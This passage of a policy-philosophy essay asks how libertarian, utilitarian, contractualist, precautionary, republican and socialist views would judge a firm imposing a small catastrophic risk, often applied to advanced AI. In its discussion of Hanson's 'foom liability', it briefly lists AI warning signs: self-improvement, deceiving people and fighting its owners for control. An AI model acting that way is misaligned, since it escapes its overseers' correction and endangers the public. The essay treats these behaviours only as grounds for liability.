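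The philosophers Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka have suggested several exceptions to this strict view of self-ownership. One is that an action doesn't violate a person's rights if it is very unlikely to harm them. Sobel objects that a government could then take people's organs by lottery, as long as each person was unlikely to be picked. Many people could also each impose a tiny risk on the same person, who might then be almost certain to die even though nobody had violated his rights.

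His most important objection for catastrophes is that a one-in-a-billion risk to one person is very different from the same risk to each of a billion people, one of whom would die on average. In the reference case, each person's risk is tiny, but the average toll is 100 deaths a year.

Eric Mack, another libertarian philosopher, gives a better reason for tolerating small risks. He argues that rights exist to let people live their own lives, so they shouldn't be defined so strictly that nobody can act. He calls the freedom people need "elbow room". This argument seems right for risks like those from lawnmowers. The legal scholar Charles Fried had earlier suggested that people might agree to accept small risks from one another in exchange for imposing their own. According to Sobel, Railton replied that the risks people impose are very unequal.

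The inequality is extreme in the reference case, because no ordinary person can put a million lives at risk in return. Driving is different, since a motorist may also be a pedestrian at other times and face the same risk. A libertarian can therefore defend driving as a fair exchange of risks and still object to the risk the firm imposes.

Another possible reply treats the gamble as an overt act. Running the reference firm for a year is like aiming a revolver at a million people, with one bullet in its 10,000 chambers, and pulling the trigger once. Rothbard lets Smith shoot Jones for pointing a gun that might not be loaded, so he already allows force when harm is uncertain. He could object that Jones is making a threat, while the firm wishes nobody ill. But the shopkeeper in the riot wished the policeman no ill either, and Rothbard thought the policeman would have been entitled to shoot him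 in self-defence.

Sobel suggests that the strength of a right should depend on how likely and how serious the harm is. His example requires an action to do at least 20 times as much good as harm. The number is only an illustration, but it gives definite results.

| Activity | Yearly value | Expected harm to others | Ratio | Allowed at 20 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference firm | $2 billion | $1 billion | 2 | No |
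| With the $100 million precaution | $1.9 billion | $500 million | 3.8 | No |
| With the risk cut to 1 in 100,000 at no cost | $2 billion | $100 million | 20 | Yes |

Driving might pass this test. American drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year, a loss of $70 billion at $10 million per death. To pass, driving would have to be worth at least 20 times that, or $1.4 trillion a year, and it probably is.

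Sobel's approach gives sensible answers to both the lawnmower and the catastrophe, but many libertarians would find its implications unacceptable. If enough good can outweigh a small violation of somebody's property rights, it may also justify a small tax to pay for a stranger's medicine. Libertarians wanted absolute rights largely to rule out such taxes.

### Liberals who judge rules by their results

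Classical liberals also favour markets and limited government, but many of them defend property rights because societies that have them do better. They can therefore accept a safety rule without first deciding whether a risk is a kind of assault. Even Locke set limits on what owners could do. *Taking Locke Seriously*, a Niskanen Center essay on climate change, lists a duty not to harm other people alongside the rights he gave owners.

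Friedrich Hayek, an economist best known for criticising central planning, wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that governments could restrict poisonous substances without destroying competition. He judged such restrictions by whether their benefits exceeded their costs. He also recognised that prices do not reflect all the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. Rothbard complained that Hayek's definition of coercion was too loose and allowed a wide range of government interference.

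Hayek cared a great deal about the form of rules, and in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he wanted them to apply to everyone and leave officials little discretion. A law requiring every chemical plant to have a containment wall would meet this test, but letting officials approve or refuse each plant as they saw fit would not. Nobody can yet write such a rule for advanced AI, so somebody has to judge each case, whether an official, an insurer or the developer.

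He also argued that officials can never collect all the knowledge that people use in a market. Prices carry much of this knowledge. When a copper mine closes, for example, the price of copper rises and builders use less of it, even if they have never heard of the mine. But no price reflects the burden that the reference firm's risk places on outsiders, so the market lacks this information as much as the regulator does.

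Richard Epstein, a law professor, relies first on private lawsuits and accepts cautious legislation where it can do better, provided the government compensates people whose property it takes. He also supports the legal principle of "live and let live", under which neighbours tolerate one another's small nuisances because everyone gains. The reference firm could not rely on this principle because its neighbours impose nothing comparable on it. Epstein does not think the government owes compensation for stopping a nuisance, so the firm's claim to compensation would depend largely on whether a 1 in 10,000 risk counts as a nuisance.

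Richard Epstein is far more hostile to drug regulation, which he attacked in *Overdose* (2006). His positions are consistent, because patients choose to take a drug and bear most of the risk themselves.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. In his view, anyone who wants to stop an invention must first make a strong case that it will do serious harm. He thinks policies designed around worst-case scenarios usually prevent the best outcomes.

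Dealing with problems as they appear is a good rule for most products. Nobody in 1995 could have listed everything people would do with the web, and an agency that demanded proof of safety first would have blocked many uses for little reason. But the rule works only if the early problems are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, and the reference firm would probably have no early problems at all.

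Thierer accepts this in principle, and would allow some precaution where a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The reference firm's harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, but a disaster expected once in 10,000 years is hardly immediate. If a danger must meet all four conditions, the firm can carry on. Requiring immediacy has much the same effect as Rothbard's requirement of an overt act, and it leaves Thierer with the same problem.

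He has also warned that worldwide limits on AI could require dangerous amounts of surveillance and international control. This is a fair concern, since governments would have to watch data centres and chip sales in every country that might cheat, though it applies more to a global ban than to ordinary safety tests.

### A formula for near misses

Some people who distrust regulators would rather charge firms for dangerous behaviour than forbid it. Fennell (2007) explains in *Property and Half-Torts* that much legal scholarship on accidents separates risky behaviour from the harm that may follow. Courts usually charge for the harm, but they could charge for the risk instead, as in Gabriel Weil's scheme for punitive damages.

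The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to do this for AI in 2023, which he called "foom liability". ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that suddenly improves itself until nobody can control it.) When an AI system does some smaller harm, its owner would pay

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where D is the damages, H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra amount, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that helped to cause the harm. These include improving itself, deceiving people, and fighting its owners for control.

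Hanson left the values of M and F open. Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3, and the system does $10 million of harm.

| Warning signs | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million |
| 2 | $180 million |
| 5 | $4.9 billion |
| 8 | $131 billion |

A court would only have to count the signs, whereas under Weil's scheme it would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Developers could work out in advance what each sign might cost them. But much of the guesswork would move to choosing F. If F were 2 instead of 3, an accident with all eight signs would cost $5.1 billion instead of $131 billion, and it isn't obvious which value is right. As under Weil's scheme, a developer whose systems had no smaller accidents would pay nothing.

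### Paying people before anything goes wrong

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI may kill everyone, has proposed "apocalypse insurance". Developers would pay people in advance for the right to put their lives at risk, because nobody would be alive to claim on ordinary insurance after an extinction. Soares considers the idea thoroughly libertarian, since he regards imposing such a risk without paying as a form of theft.

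The reference firm would owe $1 billion a year, or 12.5 cents to each of 8 billion people. It could pay this out of the $2 billion its activity is worth. Owing this money would give the firm a reason to take the $100 million precaution, as full insurance would if anyone sold it.

The price rises steeply if the firm might kill everybody.

| What might happen | Yearly chance | Owed to each person | Total a year |
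|---|---|---|---|
| A million people die | 1 in 10,000 | 12.5 cents | $1 billion |
| A million people die, with the precaution | 1 in 20,000 | 6.25 cents | $500 million |
| Everyone dies | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| Everyone dies | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 cents | $8 million |

A charge of $8 trillion a year would force the firm to close, even without a ban. These sums cover only people alive today. Soares would also charge for the loss of humanity's whole future, which would make the price much higher.

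The size of the payment depends on the probability, and estimates of that vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among people with good forecasting records and 3 per cent among specialists in AI risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the lower figure implies a payment of about $490 per person a year, or roughly $3.9 trillion in total, and the higher one about $3,850 per person, or $31 trillion. The AI industry could not pay either amount, so the scheme would in practice be a ban.

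Soares suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and the odds provide an estimate of its probability. These markets could work for the reference case, because most bettors would survive to collect. They work badly for extinction, since nobody can collect a winning bet that everyone will die. A pessimist could take money now and promise to repay more later if the world is still here, but the price of that bet would also depend on interest rates and on whether people expected him to repay.

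A developer might also offer to pay with a share of its future wealth. If it expected to own 10 per cent of a very rich future, it could offer 1 per cent to everyone else in exchange for their permission today. In theory, this could be worth far more than $1,000 each. But it would cost the developer nothing now, so it would not slow the work or make it safer. Soares would let developers borrow against their future success, which makes this problem hard to avoid. Requiring cash would prevent this, but it might also stop a project whose benefits really would be enormous.

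Holdouts are a problem for any scheme that depends on consent. If only one person in a million refused to sell, 8,000 people could each veto the reference firm. Some would sincerely object, while others would be waiting for a better offer. A court could instead fix the price at 12.5 cents and make everyone accept it. Libertarians dislike such forced sales, though Nozick allows something close to one when asking permission would be too difficult. A fixed price would also protect the poor, who might otherwise accept a cent for a risk that a rich person would not take for a dollar.

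Paying 8 billion people is expensive in itself. If each transfer cost 50 cents, the fees would come to $4 billion a year, twice what the firm's activity is worth. Combining many firms' payments into one would reduce the fees.

A charge for risk also encourages people to invent risks. A religious group might claim that a nightclub will bring down God's anger on the town and demand payment from its owner. Established companies could commission studies that find serious dangers in a newcomer's product. Rothbard's rule has the advantage of excluding such claims. He gives the example of somebody who invents a better razor blade, which costs rival makers money but does not invade their property. A court could borrow that test and charge only for a risk of physical harm, with evidence of how the harm would happen, but it would still have to decide whose evidence to believe.

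Somebody must also make the firm pay. Soares would prefer people to do this by refusing to trade with companies that don't pay, but each person would gain by quietly trading with such a company anyway. Nozick's minimal state could collect the money, since its role includes protecting people from uncompensated harm. Soares doubts that any existing institution could run the scheme, and he instead advocates an internationally enforced halt to advanced AI development.

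One country acting alone could collect only a small part of the price unless it also charged for the risk to foreigners. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the people at risk from the reference firm. If an American law charged only for the risk to Americans, the firm would pay about $43 million a year instead of $1 billion. Halving the risk would then save the firm about $21 million, so it would again refuse to spend $100 million on the precaution.

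## How do other political philosophies judge the same risk?

Libertarians ask whether the firm in the reference case violates anybody's rights, while utilitarians ask whether people are better off overall if it operates. On the figures given, people are better off, because the firm's activity is worth twice the expected harm. Utilitarians would also require the firm to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including the $100 million one that halves the risk. Halving the risk again would prevent another $250 million of harm, so the firm could skip that step if it cost $300 million.

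Governments usually apply this reasoning as cost-benefit analysis, which measures gains and losses in money. (A strict utilitarian would adjust the figures, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.)

### How much to spend against catastrophe

Some philosophers, known as longtermists, want governments to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes because human extinction would rule out an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use a calculation for the United States to argue that governments should spend much more even if future generations do not matter.

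1. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 1.85 per cent chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more.
2. Suppose the government spends $400 billion over ten years on measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new germs, and AI safety research, and this lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.
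3. Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the spending saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, although the calculation ignores everybody outside the United States. The second step is the weakest, because the 0.1-point figure is a judgement that nobody can test. The spending would still break even at about 0.06 points, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely. They also have a political reason for leaving out future generations, since counting them in full could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept.

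The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. His main case assumes a one-off 1 per cent chance, ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

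On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

A rough version of his test for whether to spend anything shows why the answers vary so much. In the main case, the removable risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's income to each person. Multiplying that by 5, for ten years of spending that is half effective, gives 3, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the result would be 0.3, and the country should spend nothing. So a tenfold disagreement about the risk, which is common among experts on AI, can change the recommended spending from a sixth of a country's income to nothing.

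### When the worst cases dominate

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper problem with cost-benefit analysis. The method works well if disasters become much rarer as they become larger. But with a "fat-tailed" risk, the probability falls so slowly that the largest disasters can dominate the total expected harm. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have little data, because we cannot rule out extreme outcomes.

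Suppose the reference firm's accident might also kill more than a million people.

| Deaths | Yearly chance, fat tail | Yearly chance, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 640 billion |
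| Total expected harm a year | $5 billion | $1.1 billion |

The firm still passes with the thin tail but fails badly with the fat tail, where four-fifths of the expected harm comes from disasters larger than the one its engineers studied.

In Weitzman's own model, the expected loss has no upper limit. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this depends on special assumptions, including that the value of a little extra income rises without limit as people approach destitution. A limit on the possible loss, such as the world's population in the table, keeps the expected loss finite, but the result then depends heavily on where the limit is and on probabilities that nobody can measure.

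Some critics would object to cost-benefit analysis even if its numbers were better, because it ignores who gains and who bears the risk. The firm's owners and customers may receive the whole $2 billion while strangers bear the risk, yet the result would be the same if everyone shared the money and the risk equally. A utilitarian can answer that the government could tax those who gain, and that any rule that ignores total benefits and harms will sometimes let more people die.

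### Contractualism before and after the event

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and we compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's example of a worker in a television transmitter room who is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. On this view, we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's loss is comparable to his pain.

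Risk complicates this, because we can judge people's objections by their prospects before the event or by what happens to them afterwards. Johann Frick, who favours judging before, imagines a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Frick would choose the second because it is the better bet for every child. Judging afterwards favours the first, because the second will have killed about 1,000 children, and each of them has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), Scanlon originally judged after the event but changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

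In the reference case, nobody has much to complain about before the event. Each of the world's 8 billion people has a 1 in 80 million chance of being killed each year, which is about an eighth of the risk of a fatal injury on one American car trip, based on a figure in Francis (2024), *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. If everyone shared the benefits equally, each person would get 25 cents a year in return for a risk valued at 12.5 cents.

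After a disaster, a million people would have the strongest possible complaint. If we gave that complaint full weight in advance, we would also have to forbid aviation, since we know some flight will eventually crash. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles either become another way of adding up harms or, applied to ordinary life, rule out all action.

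Steuwer thinks people who judge after the event should therefore discount the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be a victim. For the reference firm that chance is 1 in 10,000, so at $10 million a death, the complaint is worth $1,000. That outweighs anyone's 25 cents, so the firm would have to close. But if the $2 billion went to only 10,000 people, each would lose $200,000 from a ban, and the firm could stay open. It seems strange that the activity should become more acceptable when the same benefit goes to fewer people.

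If we judge a risk before the event, it matters where the potential victims live. If the million people at risk live in the city beside the plant, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying every year, close to an American's risk of dying on the road. They could reasonably object to bearing that risk in exchange for 25 cents. A cost-benefit analysis would treat this case the same as one where the risk is spread more widely, because the average toll is 100 deaths a year either way.

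This could reward the firm for not finding out which city its accident would destroy. Rüger raises a similar objection using an example of 26 hostages in boxes. A villain will either kill the person in one box or permanently disfigure the other 25. If we know who is in that one box, contractualists would save her. If nobody knows who is in which box, every hostage has a better prospect if the villain kills the one person, so Frick's view would allow the killing. Frick can limit this problem by excusing ignorance only when finding out would be too difficult or expensive.

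His view also has an uncomfortable implication for the $100 million precaution. Suppose the firm passes the cost on to 100 million customers, who pay $1 each. The reduction in risk is worth only 6.25 cents to each outsider. No outsider gains as much as a customer loses, so the precaution fails his test, even though its total benefit is five times its cost.

Frick accepts that contractualism is only part of morality and that people's overall well-being also counts, which would justify the precaution again. Francis objects that if well-being can settle the hard cases without letting headaches outweigh deaths, it is unclear why we need contractualism. In his main example, we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die. Under the usual versions of both contractualist views, we should save the Texans. Francis argues for saving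 the New Yorkers, of whom 800 would die on average, because a small risk of death should still count against a certain death.

### Precaution

If the firm's figure of 1 in 10,000 is only a guess, some people would ignore the probabilities and decide by the worst case. The philosopher John Rawls discussed a rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of banning the firm is losing $2 billion a year, and the worst result of allowing it is a million deaths. Maximin therefore requires a ban, even if the chance of those deaths is one in a trillion.

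Stephen Gardiner tries to avoid such extremes by limiting the rule to cases that meet four conditions adapted from Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out these conditions.

| Gardiner's condition | Does the reference case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are very insecure | Only if the 1 in 10,000 is little more than a guess |
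| People care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | Yes if the product is a slightly better paint, no if it is a vital medicine |
| The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Yes |
| The feared outcomes are realistic | Yes, if somebody can explain how the accident would happen |

So the same firm could pass or fail depending on how good its engineers' evidence is. Gardiner calls this the core of precaution, but *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary practices in navigation fit our intuitions better than any single principle.

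The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has attacked stronger versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that if a principle requires regulation whenever something might be dangerous, it also forbids regulation, because regulation might be dangerous too. Closing Germany's reactors, for example, led to more coal smoke. Defenders reply that a sensible principle applies only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works for the paint, but if the reference firm makes the only vaccine against a likely pandemic, a ban could also lead to a million deaths. Sunstein supports a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes.

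Maximin is also a poor guide for regulators because it ignores probabilities, so it cannot justify a precaution that only makes a disaster less likely. With the $100 million precaution, the worst case is still a million deaths, plus a wasted $100 million. Gardiner could answer that his rule is for deciding whether to allow an activity, and that regulators can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how carefully to run it.

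Caution can be justified even when the probabilities are reliable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown odds from giving bad outcomes extra weight when the odds are known. Anyone who gives the deaths more than twice their usual weight would close the reference firm, because its benefits are only twice the expected harm. With the precaution in place, the weight would have to exceed 3.8 to justify closing it.

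### Living at another's mercy

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which is not about the American party, defines freedom as not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

In 9,999 years out of 10,000, the reference firm hurts nobody. A utilitarian judging with hindsight would call those years a success. A republican would say it was wrong in every one of them that outsiders' lives depended on the firm's goodwill. The remedy is to give outsiders some control by letting them see the risk estimate, have a say in the rules, and appeal to a court or regulator that can stop the plant. If they have all this, the firm may operate. Pettit also opposes a regulator that answers to nobody, because outsiders would then depend on the regulator's goodwill instead of the firm's.

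This explains why someone might worry about self-regulation even when companies behave well. Anthropic, for example, can rewrite its own safety thresholds. Even if every change has been sensible, the people whose safety depends on those thresholds had no power over them.

The firm's managers deliberately choose how much to spend on safety, and outsiders have to live with that choice. This makes the risk an exercise of power, despite the objection that an accident is bad luck, which Pettit does not think takes away people's freedom. A bigger difficulty is that republicanism does not specify how much risk is too much. Citizens might follow a fair procedure and approve a firm with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. Most of the people at risk from the reference firm are also not American, so an American licence would give them no control. They would need a treaty or an international regulator,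 which somebody would also have to keep in check.

### Public ownership and Chernobyl

Socialists often trace the problem to private ownership. The economist K. William Kapp argued in *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950) that profit-seeking firms regularly shift their costs onto other people. The reference firm does this when it refuses a precaution that mainly protects outsiders. If the public owned the plant, the same people would bear the risk and receive the profit, so they would have reason to spend the $100 million. On this view, the activity may continue, but a private owner should not control it.

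Chernobyl is a hard case for this argument. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The Soviet state owned the plant, designed the reactor and employed the inspectors, and there were no shareholders. About 30 people died within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed.

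An international advisory group reported in 1992 that the reactor's designers had known about a serious fault. Inserting the control rods, which should have shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Tests at a Soviet plant in Lithuania revealed the fault in 1983, but the designers did not fix it, apparently because they thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The day before the explosion, a regional controller who needed the electricity delayed the safety test for hours, which left it to the night shift.

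People at Chernobyl took these risks without a profit motive. Officials had production targets to meet and reasons to keep bad news quiet, much as Boeing's managers did. A state that owns a plant may also be reluctant to punish it. In a 2016 study of American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned facilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized.

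Democratic socialists can reply that Soviet citizens had no real control over the plant. They could not vote out the minister, read about earlier accidents in a newspaper or join an independent union. State-owned reactors in France have run for decades without a comparable disaster, while a private company owned the reactors at Fukushima. This is a fair defence of public ownership, but it implies that public ownership is not enough. Public and private plants both need an inspector from outside the body that runs them.

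### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could carry out the dangerous activity. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been useful or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at preventing its use. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from common materials.

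Ordinary policing would fail against such a weapon. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, and a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom suggests that preventing this might require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, with officials stepping in when software detects something suspicious. He also thinks the world might need stronger global government, since one country could otherwise shelter the culprits. He does not recommend building this surveillance system now.

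One reference firm at a known address requires an inspector but not universal surveillance. If the method spread and 10,000 groups ran the same activity, however, we should expect about one catastrophe a year. Bostrom's argument therefore applies most to technologies that keep getting cheaper, as training an AI model to a given standard has done.

A world government able to watch everybody might itself be a catastrophe. A tyrant who took it over could detect any opposition early, and there would be no foreign rival to help the opposition. The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is 1 in 20,000 a year, half the reference firm's risk, but such a government would harm billions of people instead of a million.

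Bostrom acknowledges this danger but argues that once somebody has drawn a black ball, even a large risk of tyranny might be worth taking, since the alternative is near-certain devastation. This argument is much less persuasive before anyone has drawn one, because the surveillance would bring its dangers immediately and we may never need its protection. Where a technology depends on scarce parts, governments can monitor the parts instead of the people, as they try to do with AI chips.

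### Where the views agree

| View | May the reference firm operate? | Must it take the $100 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Yes, unless the risk has a fat tail | Yes |
| Contractualism, judged before | Yes, if the risk is spread widely | Not if each customer loses more than any outsider gains |
| Contractualism, judged after | Not if each person's benefit is small | Yes |
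| Gardiner's precaution | Not if the estimate is a guess and the benefits are minor | Maximin gives no reason to |
| Republicanism | Only if outsiders can check its power | If the public, through a fair procedure, demands it |
| Socialism | Only under public control | Yes |
| Bostrom's hypothesis | Yes, while few others can copy it | It does not say |

All of these views reject the firm's own calculation, which counts only what it could lose in court. Most would require the precaution or let a public body require it. The two exceptions come from not adding up small gains and from ignoring probabilities, and defenders of either view can appeal to other principles to avoid the result.

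These philosophies disagree much more about whether the firm should operate at all. Some of this disagreement is about facts. A utilitarian and a follower of Gardiner could both favor closing the firm if its engineers had guessed the risk, and allowing it to operate if their estimate was sound. Better evidence would not settle the rest. Even if the risk were 1 in 10 million, a republican would object to a private firm that nobody could overrule, while a utilitarian would welcome the $2 billion.

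Almost everyone here still has a reason to start by having someone independent of the firm check its risk estimate and publish the result. The utilitarian needs the estimate for the calculation, Gardiner needs to know whether to trust it, and the people at risk need it before they can reasonably accept or reject anything.
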